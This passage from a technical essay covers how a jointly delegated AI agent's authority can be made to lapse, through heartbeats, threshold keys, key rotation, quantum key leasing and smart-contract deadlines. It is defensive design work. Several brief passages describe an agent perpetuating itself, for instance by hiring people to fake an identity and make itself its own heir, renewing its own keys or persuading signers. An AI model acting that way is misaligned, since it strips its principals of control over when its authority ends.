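The limit on the overrun holds only if the relying party's clock is roughly right. In Deochake's tests, a clock 30 seconds slow stretched the overrun from 40 seconds to 70, while a clock 30 seconds fast eliminated it. A fast clock is safer, but it may lock out agents that still have authority. A workstation with a slow clock may likewise use a lease that has expired by the server's clock, while a fast clock only makes it request an extension too early.

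The parent must also keep its heartbeat key secret. Anyone who steals it can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and the only remedy is to tell every relying party to stop trusting the key, which is ordinary revocation with all its delays. Deochake assumes that the key sits in secure hardware, which signs messages without revealing it, and that only a physical or similarly specialised attack could then misuse it. That seems optimistic, because a program that has taken over the parent's computer might get the hardware to sign a heartbeat without having access to the key.

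Finally, relying parties need to know which heartbeat keys to trust. In Deochake's system, this starts with a root authority that everyone trusts and no attacker can take over. Ten shopkeepers with equal standing have no such authority, but the credential they sign together could list their heartbeat keys instead.

Even when all these conditions hold, heartbeats may not stop work that a provider has already accepted, as Zhu and Wang note. Expiry dates have the same limitation.

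### Heartbeats from seven of ten principals

Deochake's protocol gives every agent a single parent. The version below, for ten principals, is an extension of it and is untested.

The joint agent would have to create its own private key, because none of the ten should be able to place orders in its name. In the original scheme, the parent derives the child's key and so could sign as the child. The credential the ten sign on day 1 would contain the joint agent's public key, the ten heartbeat keys and the number k of fresh heartbeats required. Each heartbeat would name the coalition and the current term, so that nobody could reuse it for another coalition or term.

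With every order, the joint agent attaches the latest heartbeat it has from each shopkeeper. The supplier checks the signatures and accepts the order only if

(number of heartbeats no older than Wmax) ≥ k.

Checking ten heartbeats would take less than a thousandth of a second at the speed Deochake measured.

The limit on the overrun stays the same, but it is counted from the day too few principals are still signing. If k of n principals must sign, that is the day the (n − k + 1)th principal stops. When seven of ten must sign, it is the day the fourth stops. If four of the ten shopkeepers stop on days 5, 12, 20 and 41, the joint agent's authority ends by day 41 + 28 = 69.

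A threshold also keeps the coalition from lapsing when a few members forget to send a heartbeat. If each shopkeeper independently misses one week in five, the chance that a given shopkeeper has missed the last four weeks is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the supplier needs heartbeats from all ten, the chance that at least one is out of date is about 1.6% at any time. If it needs only seven, the chance of a false denial is negligible. But people are less independent than this assumes. They take holidays in the same month, and if they all sign with the same app, one bad update could stop all ten heartbeats.

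### A signal without a willing person

It would be easier for the joint agent to send the weekly heartbeat itself, but the heartbeat would then continue until someone stopped the agent. The agent's signature proves only that it is running and still has its key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for proving an agent's identity with a key held in hardware, separates this proof from evidence of human approval. The relying party checks the agent's signature and, for actions that need it, also checks that a human has approved that particular action.

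Even a signal that is supposed to come from a person can continue after that person is incapacitated. In January 2003 a passenger train from Sydney overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, where the limit was 60 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. The train had a dead-man pedal, which was meant to apply the brakes if the driver's foot relaxed. According to *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official report on the crash, the driver had very probably become incapacitated at the controls. The investigators tested volunteers of the driver's build in a simulator and found that the weight of a limp driver's legs could hold the pedal in position.

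Some drivers had also defeated the pedal on purpose, by wedging a signal flag's handle between it and the desk. The investigators examined a random sample of 29 cars and found matching wear marks in every one, though maintenance staff may have made some of them. The pedal took at least 84 newtons to engage, but as little as 39 to 54 to hold in place.

The ten shopkeepers would also be tempted to avoid signing by hand each week. One might tell their own agent to sign every Monday. Another might sign 13 heartbeats on day 1, dated a week apart, and leave them all with the joint agent. Deochake allows a parent to sign heartbeats in advance when it expects to be offline, but advises keeping the supply small because they stay valid after the parent stops. A 13-week supply would in effect restore the 90-day credential, because the joint agent would need no new signature from that shopkeeper during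 that time.

Railways deal with a wedged pedal by adding vigilance control. A light comes on at intervals, followed by a sound, and the train brakes if the driver doesn't respond. An analysis for the public inquiry concluded that such a system would have prevented this accident. The shopkeepers could do something similar if each heartbeat had to include a random number that a relying party published that week, so that nobody could sign months ahead. A shopkeeper could still let an agent sign. Requiring a fingerprint on the shopkeeper's phone before each signature would make that harder, but a fingerprint given without reading anything is weak evidence of consent.

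### When silence triggers an act

Some dead-man switches take power away. A lawnmower's blade stops when the user lets go of the handle, and the heartbeats described so far work the same way. Others start a new action when the signal stops, such as a program that publishes a set of files if its owner hasn't logged in for a week. The ten might also want a switch of this second kind, such as a smart contract that pays back the treasury after a long silence.

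A mistaken trigger can be harder to undo with the second kind. If a broken app silences all ten shopkeepers and suppliers start refusing orders, the ten can fix the app, sign again and carry on buying. They may not be able to recover a payout that went to an old account. The second kind also gives people a reason to cause the silence. Anyone who can block the shopkeepers' messages can already interrupt the buying, and if silence releases money, they can also choose when it is released. It therefore makes sense to require a longer silence for the payout than for the loss of authority, with warnings in between.

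Easy restarting also has a drawback, because a supplier that checks only the latest heartbeats can't tell that there was a gap. A coalition whose heartbeats stopped on day 20 and whose authority lapsed on day 48 would regain that authority on day 75 if seven people signed again, perhaps because the joint agent had asked them to. If the ten want a long silence to be final, they need a relying party that keeps a record of it, or a rule that the coalition must then get a new credential.

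### Death, incapacity and mistaken silence

Two speculative designs from 2026 explore what happens to agents whose principals die. Neither is a working system, so they are useful mainly for the failures they identify. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents on a blockchain that pay for their own computing. When the owner dies or loses the key, the agent keeps running, because nothing on the blockchain shows whether the owner is dead or asleep. Their fictional standard, dated 2035, requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Once a registry has confirmed the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, a community vote chooses a new owner.

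Hu and Fangting then identify ways their own proposal could be abused. Criminals could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or conceal a real death so that the agents keep earning for whoever holds the keys. Worst of all, a system that hands over valuable agents when a certain person dies gives someone a reason to kill that person.

Heartbeats that only remove authority avoid most of this, because nobody has to establish that anyone has died. If one of the ten shopkeepers dies on day 30, relying parties will stop counting that person by day 58, as they would if the shopkeeper were in hospital or had lost their phone. The remaining nine can keep the joint agent running. The heirs still have to claim the $100,000 in the usual way. A relative or an agent with access to the dead shopkeeper's phone could also keep sending heartbeats, much as the driver's legs held down the pedal.

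A switch that pays out on silence still needs a way to establish death. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) describe a will that, when its author dies, starts an AI agent and gives it money to spend. They observe that a living person can prove they are alive with one signature, but only other people can testify to a death, so their protocol treats silence as evidence that grows stronger with time. Anyone who puts down a deposit can claim that the will's author has died. Official registry records, statements from chosen witnesses and the length of the silence all count as evidence for the claim, and the weaker the evidence, the longer others have to challenge it. If the will's author gives any authenticated sign of life, the claim is cancelled and the claimant loses the deposit.

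The shopkeepers could copy the veto for a payout, so that one signature during a waiting period would stop it. But that signature should be a different message from the weekly heartbeat, because somebody who signs to show that they are alive has not agreed to another week of bulk buying.

Hu and Long also let guardians suspend a death claim when the author is incapacitated but alive. The important choice for the ten is what a guardian may do. A guardian who can only delay a payout protects the sick person's money without extending the joint agent's authority. If the guardian can also send heartbeats, the coalition may continue on the apparent consent of someone who cannot give it.

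No waiting period removes every error. Hu and Long accept that their system will eventually declare dead some people who have vanished but are alive. No relying party could tell a shopkeeper who spends three months out of contact from one who has died. Hu and Long also accept that the system can flag a coerced sign of life but not prevent it.

In the last round of Hu and Fangting's story, the agent obeys the rules. It buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and registers the resulting fictitious human as its heir, so it inherits itself. The same trick would work on any coalition that counts heartbeats without controlling who can join the list. If the joint agent could add keys or replace lost ones, it would need only seven keys of its own to supply every heartbeat the suppliers require.

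## Key rotation that needs the principals' signatures

The joint agent can't put its own keys on the list if every change to the list needs the shopkeepers' signatures. The same requirement can make the coalition lapse. Key rotation gives the joint agent a new signing key each term, and relying parties accept the new key only if enough principals have signed for it. If too few sign, the old key expires without a replacement.

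This works only if the key itself changes. A common technique called share refresh looks similar from outside, but it replaces only the shares of the key that several people hold, so the old key stays in force.

### One key, several holders

A threshold key is a signing key split into shares so that a set number of holders must cooperate to use it. The usual way to split it relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line. Suppose that the secret key is the number 5, and that any two of three holders should be able to use it. Real keys are far larger, but the arithmetic works the same way with small numbers modulo 17, which means that after 16 the count starts again at 0. Take a random slope, say 3, and the line

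f(x) = 5 + 3x.

The three holders get the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The secret is the value at 0, which any two holders can compute. The first two get it from 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. A single holder learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one line through that holder's share, for instance the 8 at 1. A 7-of-10 key uses a curve that takes seven points to determine.

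Holders can also sign without ever putting the secret together. Kao (2026), in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*, does this for ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. In simplified form, the main part of a signature is

z = y + c × s,

where s is the secret key, c is a number that depends on the message, and y is a random number used once. The holders have shares of y as well as of s, and each of them does this sum on their own shares. Suppose c is 3 and y is 4, shared by the line 4 + x, so that the first two holders have 5 and 6. They send 5 + 3 × 8 = 29, which is 12 modulo 17, and 6 + 3 × 11 = 39, which is 5. Combining these as before gives 2 × 12 − 5 = 19, or 2. Someone with the whole key would have got the same answer, since 4 + 3 × 5 is also 19.

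Existing software accepts Kao's signatures without changes. In two of the three versions, each attempt took under a tenth of a second even when 32 of 45 holders had to take part, although more than half of the attempts fail and need repeating, as they do for a single ML-DSA signer. In one version, meant for human approval, the signers prepare their random numbers ahead of time and then have a window, such as five minutes, to respond. The weakness is in the setup, where a trusted dealer creates the key and hands out the shares. A dealer who kept a copy could sign alone, so the ten shopkeepers would do better with a method in which the holders generate the key together and nobody ever has all of it.

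They could also have relying parties count separate signatures, as SPKI allows, instead of using a split key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a rule of this kind for governing an AI agent, with three people's keys. In 1,000 trials of each attack, the software rejected every submission that had too few signatures or counted the same key twice. Those trials test the code, but they can't show whether three keys belong to three people. If one shopkeeper's nephew set up all ten phones, for example, he may have all ten keys.

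Separate signatures let a supplier see who signed, which a threshold signature hides because it looks like any other signature. But every relying party must be able to count separate signatures, and standards for agents are only beginning to include this. *HDP* (2026), a protocol that records which human authorised an agent, has several principals sign one after another and leaves simultaneous signing by a set number of them to a later version.

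### Refreshing the shares keeps the old key

A thief who breaks into one holder's phone in March and another's in June ends up with two shares, which is enough to recover the secret in the small example. As a remedy, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues proposed in *Proactive secret sharing* (1995) that the holders regularly replace their shares with new shares of the same secret. To do this, they add a line whose value at 0 is 0 to the old line. In the example, adding 4x gives the new line 5 + 7x and the new shares 12, 2 and 9.

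The first two new shares still give the secret, since 2 × 12 − 2 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. But if the thief combines the first holder's old share with the second holder's new one, he gets 2 × 8 − 2 = 14, which is wrong. Nobody should know the slope 4, because anyone who did could turn an old share into a new one. Each holder therefore contributes a random slope. If these are 1, 6 and 14, they add up to 21, which is 4 modulo 17.

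*PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) uses the same method for servers that have to guard one secret for many years. The public key stays the same through every refresh, so a database that depends on it never needs rebuilding. The servers can also pass the secret to a different set of servers with a different threshold. Blockchain Commons' *Refreshing FROST Shares* describes similar options for FROST, a threshold signature method. A group can add or drop members or change the threshold without changing its public key.

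These features help a coalition survive, and none makes it lapse. After the refresh, the old shares 8 and 11 still give 5. If seven of the ten holders have kept their old shares, they can keep signing, and suppliers will accept the signatures because the public key hasn't changed. Refresh protects the holders against an outsider who collects shares slowly, but at the end of a term the holders themselves may want to carry on.

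The public key also does not show who holds the shares. Seven holders could move the secret to a new group of three without suppliers noticing. A refresh does not reliably shut out an expelled member either, because that member and six others with old shares would still have the seven needed.

### A new public key for each term

For the coalition's authority to end, the public key has to change and relying parties have to drop the old one. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2025) describes this as the usual way to take back a lent key and notes two drawbacks. The owner has to announce the new public key to everybody, and people who haven't heard will keep using the old one for a while. This is unavoidable with ordinary computers, because a borrower can copy a key and use the copy for as long as others accept it.

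Software updates already work much as the ten would need. The Update Framework, a design for protecting updates from attackers, lets several people hold keys for the same role and requires a set number of them to sign. Automated keys may not sign for any role that users' computers ultimately trust. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* compares the arrangement to an election in which a quorum of rarely used root keys chooses the keys for daily work. According to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, every signed file also has an expiry date, and users' computers can refuse a file older than one they have already seen.

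For the shopkeepers, a renewal could go like this:

1. On day 75 the joint agent creates a new pair of keys and sends the ten principals the public one.
2. Each principal who wants to continue signs a statement that contains the coalition's name, the term number, the new public key and the dates of the new term, day 91 to day 180.
3. Once seven have signed, the joint agent sends the statement to its bank, its cloud host and its suppliers.
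4. Each of them checks the signatures against the principals' keys it stored on day 1, checks that the term number is one higher than the last, and switches to the new public key when day 91 begins.
5. A relying party that has received no such statement by the end of day 90 drops the old key and accepts no later renewal of this coalition.

The fifth step stops a lapsed coalition from restarting unnoticed. It is strict enough that a supplier whose mail server was down that week will also drop the joint agent, and the principals will have to introduce it again.

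Signing new dates for the old key would be easier than replacing it, but a copy of the private key stolen in the first term would become usable again in the second. A cloud host that checked only whether the public key was on its list of permitted users would also treat a renewed coalition and a lapsed one alike.

The principals also have to sign with keys that the joint agent can't use. If the agent could use its old key to sign for the new one, it could renew itself forever.

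### Who holds the shares

Suppose the ten shopkeepers' agents hold the shares of the key that approves renewals. Seven agents can approve a new term in about a second, but their signature shows only that seven programs agreed. If the shopkeepers themselves hold the shares, the signature is more likely to reflect what people want. That key isn't practical for everyday business, though, because the joint agent may place 20 orders an hour, which is too many for the shopkeepers to sign.

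For large payments, the agent and its user can share control. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes accounts in which the agent prepares a payment and contributes its share of the signature, and the user's phone or hardware wallet (a small device that stores keys) must contribute another. A service that checks spending limits can be a third required signer and can withhold its share. A thief who takes over the agent's computer gets only one of the required shares.

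A plain threshold doesn't guarantee this mixture. If ten agents and ten principals each hold one share of a 14-of-20 key, the agents need to win over only four principals. To require both sides, the principals can write the secret as a sum, such as 5 = 9 + 13 modulo 17. The joint agent holds the 9, and the principals split the 13 by a 7-of-10 rule.

A principal's own device can require a human act before it signs. Passkeys, which replace passwords on many phones and computers, sign only after a human gesture. *Agent Authenticator* proposes a design in which the phone shows its owner a plain-language summary of what an agent may do, and the owner's passkey signs a short code computed from the full text. The design needs no change to existing passkeys, but nobody has yet built all of it. Shopkeepers could sign renewals in the same way.

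Locking the key in a chip is not enough without the gesture. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) points out that once a signing session is open, the chip can't distinguish a request its owner intended from one that an attacker hid in an email the agent read. The proposed system compares each request with something the owner committed to beforehand, and asks a person when there is nothing to compare it with. On day 1 the ten could commit to the terms of any renewal, such as the same members, the same purpose and no more than $100,000 each. Their phones would then refuse any request with different terms and ask for a yes or no to requests that match.

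### How many have to sign

*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, on Schneier on Security, reports that in November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society for people who study codes and ciphers, had to annul its own election. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to reveal the result, and all three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude. Moti Yung, one of the four people who wrote the 1995 paper on share refresh, lost his part, so nobody could recover the result. The association reran the election under a new rule that any two trustees could reveal the result.

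A coalition faces the same choice each time it renews. If each of ten principals signs with probability p, independently of the others, and the rule requires k signatures, the chance of renewal is the sum

C(10, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ

over every j from k to 10, where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of ten. The table gives the results for people who almost always sign (p = 0.95) and for people who might as well toss a coin (p = 0.5).

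| Signatures required | One renewal, p = 0.95 | Four renewals, p = 0.95 | One renewal, p = 0.5 | Four renewals, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.599 | 0.129 | 0.001 | about 10⁻¹² |
| 8 of 10 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.055 | 0.000009 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.172 | 0.0009 |

If the 0.95 describes principals who all want to continue but sometimes forget to sign, a coalition that needs all ten signatures has a 40% chance of ending at the first deadline and about a one in eight chance of lasting through four. Reminders that raise p to 0.99 increase the chance of lasting through four to 67%. If seven of the ten signatures are enough, forgetting has little effect.

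The columns for p = 0.5 show the drawback of a 7-of-10 rule, which renews a coalition of indifferent members about one time in six. Requiring eight signatures cuts this to about one in eighteen and has little downside if the reminders work. Eight may well be the better threshold for a coalition that is supposed to end when interest fades.

Real people don't all sign with the same probability, and their decisions aren't independent. If five shopkeepers are keen and sign with probability 0.95, and five want to leave and sign with probability 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but a 7-of-10 rule renews the coalition less than 2% of the time. The rule is therefore much less likely to renew a divided coalition than an indifferent one. The figures for four renewals at p = 0.5 are probably too low, because someone who signed last time is likely to sign again.

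### When software does the renewing

The arithmetic is useful only if a signature reflects what the person wants. On the web, certificate renewal has become a weaker sign of what the site owner wants as certificate lifetimes have shortened. Most owners don't want to renew by hand every month or two, so they use software built on ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), a protocol for proving control of a domain and obtaining a certificate with nobody present.

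One common form of proof uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. The issuer creates a one-time code, and the site's software publishes it in the domain's DNS records. Writing for Let's Encrypt, Frank (2026) explains in *DNS-PERSIST-01* that each success is fresh evidence of control, but that many sites have to keep the credentials for changing their DNS records spread across their machines. A new method, which Let's Encrypt planned to introduce in the second quarter of 2026, avoids this. The site owner publishes one lasting record that names the issuer and the owner's account, and the issuer relies on it for every later renewal. The record never expires unless the owner adds an end date. Frank advises owners who add one to set up reminders so that the permission doesn't run out unexpectedly.

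*Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Challenge for Persistent DNS TXT Record Validation* (Heurich, Birge-Lee and Slaughter, 2026), a draft standard, also lets the issuer check for the record as soon as a request arrives and approve the request immediately. Heurich et al. acknowledge that the step they remove might have given an owner time to notice that someone had taken over the account, and they recommend notifications or logs instead. The owner must delete the record to withdraw an issuer's permission.

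Certificates that expire after a few weeks can now be issued under a permission that lasts until somebody revokes it. This is reasonable for websites, because a certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain, and a record still in the domain's DNS is decent evidence of that. But renewing the coalition is meant to show that people still want it, which no standing record can do. Checking the record more often doesn't bring a person back into the process, because the record will pass every check.

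The shopkeepers could leave renewals to their agents, as they might with heartbeats. If seven do so and each of their agents signs with probability 0.999, the coalition renews with probability of at least 0.993, whatever the seven now think of it. In practice, the coalition then lasts until it is revoked, although the agents still sign a renewal every 90 days.

### What it costs to ask people

A passkey is the most direct remedy, but like a fingerprint used to approve a heartbeat signal, it doesn't show that anyone has read the request. Each request could therefore begin with what the joint agent bought in the past term, how much of each person's $100,000 is left and what the agent plans to do next, and it could leave every answer unselected.

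If reading this takes ten minutes per renewal, ten people with about four renewals a year spend between six and seven hours a year on it altogether, which is not much for a million dollars. But someone in twenty coalitions would face about 80 renewals and more than 13 hours of reading a year, and would soon be tempted to hand the job to an agent again.

A compromise is to let software renew, but only a few times in a row. The optional end date on the DNS record has a similar effect. If the shopkeepers' agents may sign three renewals before a person has to sign one, each shopkeeper reads one account a year instead of four. Relying parties would need to tell the agents' signatures from the people's, for example by listing two keys for each principal, one for the agent and one for the passkey. The coalition could then last 360 days between human signatures, though an attentive person could stop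 it at any of the three renewals in between.

The ten might also review only changes closely. A renewal on the terms they committed to on day 1 would need a quick yes, while a new member, a new purpose or a larger budget would need the full account and perhaps nine signatures. This saves time when little is at stake, but it would miss a coalition whose terms stay the same while its members' reasons for joining disappear. A capable joint agent might still persuade people to sign, however much they read.

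### Making sure the old key is gone

Once every relying party has dropped the old public key, it hardly matters whether the joint agent still has the private one, but usually a few have not dropped it. A small supplier may have missed the announcement, for example. Decryption keys add another risk. If a supplier encrypts a confidential price list with the old public key on day 92, anyone who still has the old private key can read it. The ten would therefore like proof that the old private key no longer exists.

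For share refresh, Sharma and Srivastava's guarantee also depends on honest servers erasing their old shares after each refresh. Nobody can check this from outside, because a machine could have copied anything it stored as ordinary data. A holder who reports deleting a share may unknowingly have a copy in last week's backup. In *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) note that secure erasure is hard in practice, but that refresh on ordinary computers requires it.

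The practical substitute is to keep the key in hardware it cannot leave. In *Agent Authenticator*'s design, a separate program keeps the agent's keys in a secure chip, which can give relying parties evidence that the key is inside. Before each signature, the program checks that the human-signed permission has not expired. A key on a local machine lasts only until that permission expires or someone revokes it, while a key in the cloud lasts for one task. On day 91 the joint agent would therefore be unable to produce signatures, which would protect even a supplier that never checks dates.

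This guarantee depends on the security of the chip and the program around it. The design does not cover physical attacks on the chip or attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine. If the joint agent runs the computer that holds its keys, it may have such rights, so the ten should have somebody else run that computer.

### Keys whose holders can prove they gave them up

"Secure key leasing" uses quantum physics to let the holder of a key prove that they can no longer use it, a proof that no ordinary chip can provide. It works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state in one way destroys what a different measurement would have revealed.

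Key leasing is easiest to follow for a key that decrypts messages, as in *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption* (Xu and Takeuchi, 2026). The lender builds the key from many parts. Each part has two ordinary keys, either of which will work. In some parts the lender stores one of the two, and in others a quantum combination of both, with a hidden plus or minus sign. The borrower doesn't know which parts are which, but can still decrypt with the whole key as often as needed.

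To give the key up, the borrower measures every part in the way that reveals the signs. This destroys the ordinary keys and leaves a string of digits, which the borrower sends to the lender as a certificate. The lender knows the signs and checks the string against them. A borrower who had kept a working key would have almost no chance of sending a string that passes this check.

The shopkeepers would need this for signing keys. *Revocable Quantum Digital Signatures* (Morimae, Poremba and Yamakawa, 2023) gave the first construction, partly as an alternative to keys with an expiry date, which need a date fixed in advance and synchronized clocks. The construction's drawback is that each signature contains all the earlier ones. At 20 orders an hour, the joint agent signs 43,200 orders in a term, so the last signature would contain the other 43,199.

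Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa removed this problem in 2025. In their scheme, the key and the signatures stay the same size however many orders the joint agent signs, and the certificate is an ordinary string that the agent could send by email. They proved that the borrower can't produce new signatures after giving a valid certificate, provided that finding short solutions to certain systems of equations is hard even for quantum computers. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu, 2025) extended the result to borrowers who work together. If each of the ten shopkeepers' agents borrows a key, the guarantee holds only once all ten keys have come back, so a single missing certificate leaves the group able to sign.

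*Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (2024) shows how to split an ordinary secret into quantum shares that holders can verifiably destroy, which protects the secret even from someone who eventually collects enough of them. Cojocaru and colleagues proved that quantum computers would allow shares to be refreshed without trusting anyone to erase anything, but their method needs some of the most demanding tools in cryptography.

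All of this is theory, and practical use looks distant. The joint agent would have to keep a delicate quantum state intact for 90 days while signing with it thousands of times. Xu and Takeuchi note that earlier protocols are prone to errors in the lender's quantum computer and in the channel. In their worked example, their own protocol still certifies deletion when up to about 2% of the key's parts are corrupted. It covers only decryption keys, and they leave signatures as an open problem. Some other protocols let the lender send the key over an ordinary connection, but require a quantum calculation that Xu and Takeuchi think would be hard for current experiments.

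Even with perfect hardware, leasing wouldn't make a key lapse, because the borrower has to choose to measure it. A joint agent that declines can keep signing until relying parties drop the public key, and the lender learns only that no certificate has arrived. Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu mention a service that refunds customers who return their keys within a trial period. The ten could similarly hold back a deposit until the certificate arrives.

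## Smart contracts that return a joint treasury at a deadline

The ten shopkeepers could put the whole $1,000,000 into a smart contract, rather than just a deposit. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and releases them by fixed rules. The joint agent could then spend the money only through that program, which would stop sending payments after day 90.

A blockchain is a record of accounts and payments. Many independent computers keep identical copies of it, adding one block of transactions at a time. On Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, an ordinary account belongs to whoever has its private key. Ethereum Homestead's *Account Types, Gas, and Transactions* also describes contract accounts, which each have a balance and a program. No private key controls a contract account, so money leaves it only when its program sends it. The shopkeepers would hold their dollars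 as stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to exchange for a dollar each.

When a deadline passes on Ethereum, a contract does nothing until somebody calls it. "Contracts don't run on their own," as O'Reilly's *Transactions* puts it. Every run begins with a signed message from an ordinary account, and one contract can call another only during such a run. Chainlink's *What Is Scheduled Smart Contract Execution?* explains that the computers on the network have to agree on every result and might disagree if contracts followed their own timers. This doesn't rule out scheduling entirely, because Massa's *Autonomous Smart Contracts* describes a blockchain that lets contracts schedule their own later runs. In *EIP-7833*, Kambakhsh (2024) proposed something similar for Ethereum, with contracts paying to have a function called in the next block, but the proposal has stalled.

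### A spending guard and a payout

The contract can still enforce the deadline with a guard, a line of code that compares the time with the deadline before each payment. If the joint agent asks for money on day 91, the guard blocks the payment. If nobody calls the contract, the money stays where it is. Neither case requires the principals to act.

Paying the money back, however, requires somebody to call the contract. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) makes the same distinction for services that call contracts on a schedule. These services are responsible for timing, while the contract's own rules keep the assets safe. A broken or malicious service could delay the shopkeepers' payout but not redirect it.

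A simplified treasury contract could look like this:

```
members   = the ten principals, each with a fixed payout address
agent_key = the joint agent's current key
term      = 1
term_end  = start + 90 days
paid[m]   = 0 for every member m
total_paid = 0

spend(payee, amount):
    require caller == agent_key
    require now < term_end
    send amount to payee

renew(new_key, next_term, signatures):
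    require term_end - 15 days <= now < term_end
    require next_term == term + 1
    require 7 different members signed (this contract, next_term, new_key)
    agent_key = new_key
    term = next_term
    term_end = term_end + 90 days

claim(m):
    require now >= term_end
    require m is a member
    share = (balance + total_paid) / 10 - paid[m]
    paid[m] = paid[m] + share
    total_paid = total_paid + share
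    send share to m's payout address
```

In this code, "now" means the time of the block that contains the transaction. If the joint agent sends a payment just before midnight on day 90 and the network includes it in a block after midnight, the payment fails. The contract always checks the deadline at the moment the money moves, whereas a bank might check the agent's authority only when it receives the instruction.

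The renewal function works only in the last 15 days of a term, so nobody can add several terms at once. After the deadline it stops working for good, and the contract accepts only claims. If all ten decide to continue on day 91, they need a new contract.

If the joint agent has spent $400,000 by the deadline, each shopkeeper can claim $60,000. The formula counts money already paid out in earlier claims, so the order of the claims doesn't matter. If a supplier later refunds $50,000 to the contract, each shopkeeper can claim another $5,000.

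The main advantage of a deadline over a closing vote is that a fading coalition doesn't have to organise its own end. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, reports on a blockchain project that once held over $6 billion and needed a vote of its token holders to close. The proposal passed only on the second attempt, after the project cut the required votes from 3 billion to 300 million. Under the shopkeepers' contract, low turnout would have ended the project automatically.

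### Getting somebody to call

Each shopkeeper has a good reason to call the claim function, since it may pay up to $100,000, but some people still won't. In 2016 an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts, and investors could later claim refunds from recovery contracts. Crypto Valley Journal's *TheDAO relaunches as Ethereum Security Fund with 220 million dollars* reports that about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, was recovered, and that 70,500 was still unclaimed nearly ten years later. That is under 1%, but ether's price had risen so much that the unclaimed amount could endow a $220 million fund. In a coalition of ten, one person who never claims leaves a tenth of the money unclaimed.

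The claim function above lets anybody, such as a relative or another shopkeeper, call it on a member's behalf, because the money can go only to that member's fixed address. But if the member has lost the key to that address, the call would send the money where nobody can use it. Letting seven members change an eighth member's address would solve this, but the seven could also use that power to take the eighth member's share.

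A stranger will call the contract only for a reward. Ethereum Alarm Clock, an early scheduling service, relied on incentives to get people to carry out scheduled transactions. The treasury could likewise pay the caller $20 out of each claim. A fixed reward stops attracting callers when the network's fee rises above it, so the contract could instead start the reward at $1 and raise it by $1 an hour up to a limit.

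The shopkeepers could also hire a service such as Gelato, which monitors for a date or condition and then sends the transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes Gelato as a common tool for this. Chainlink uses a network of computers with different operators, so one failure doesn't stop the job. But Chainlink warns that the network stops monitoring when the customer's prepaid balance runs out. This could easily happen to a coalition that its members have forgotten.

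Services also close. OpenZeppelin (2025) announced that it would shut down its hosted platform, Defender, on July 1, 2026. Chainlink is retiring its original automation product and tells customers in its migration guide to rebuild their jobs on the successor, usually with an additional contract in between. Most services will probably last through one 90-day term, but a coalition that renews for several years may outlast the service it hired.

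The ten would do better to let anyone trigger a claim, and to add a reward for triggering the payout of shares still unclaimed after a month. Chainlink advises developers to let only the service's own addresses call an automated function, but this payout's money would then be stuck if the service disappeared. The date check and the fixed addresses already make an early or hostile call harmless.

### Refunds signed before the deposit

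Bitcoin offers another method. *A New Look at the Refund Mechanism in the Bitcoin Payment Protocol* (2018) explains that a Bitcoin payment attaches conditions to an amount of money, and any later transaction that meets them can spend it. The conditions can require signatures from a certain number of listed keys or freeze the money until a certain time.

Suppose that the ten shopkeepers' agents each hold a key, and that any seven keys can spend a shared amount. The ten can arrange a refund as follows:

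1. They prepare a transaction that would move everyone's money into the shared amount, but do not send it.
2. They prepare a refund that would return each person's share, with a lock that makes it invalid before day 91. Seven agents sign it.
3. Each shopkeeper stores a copy of the signed refund, and only then do they send the deposit.
4. From day 91, any one of the ten can send the refund to the network.

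Signing the refund before depositing protects the agents from extortion. If they deposited first, any four agents could withhold their signatures and bargain over the trapped money. According to *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* (2022), a later addition to Bitcoin lets the deposit's conditions include the refund date, so a depositor can write the refund afterward without the other side's signature.

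A pre-signed refund is awkward for a treasury in daily use because it covers one particular amount. When the agents spend $40,000, they use up the old amount and create a new one from the change, which the old refund doesn't cover. They would have to sign another refund with every purchase, which is manageable for a reserve that the coalition rarely touches but not for a treasury that handles 20 orders an hour. The network fee set at signing may also be too low by the time anyone needs the refund. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) describes a way of signing that lets someone add to the fee later.

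A more serious limitation is that Bitcoin's time locks can set the earliest date for a payment but not the latest. Bitcoin has no equivalent of the spending guard, so seven agents who can spend the shared amount on day 90 can still spend it on day 91, until someone sends the refund and the network records it.

### Messages that unlock on a date

Time-lock encryption applies a similar lock to information. In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described two ways to keep a message unreadable until a future time. One is a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing. To open it, a computer has to find

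2^(2^t) mod n,

which means starting with 2, squaring it t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Every squaring needs the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one.

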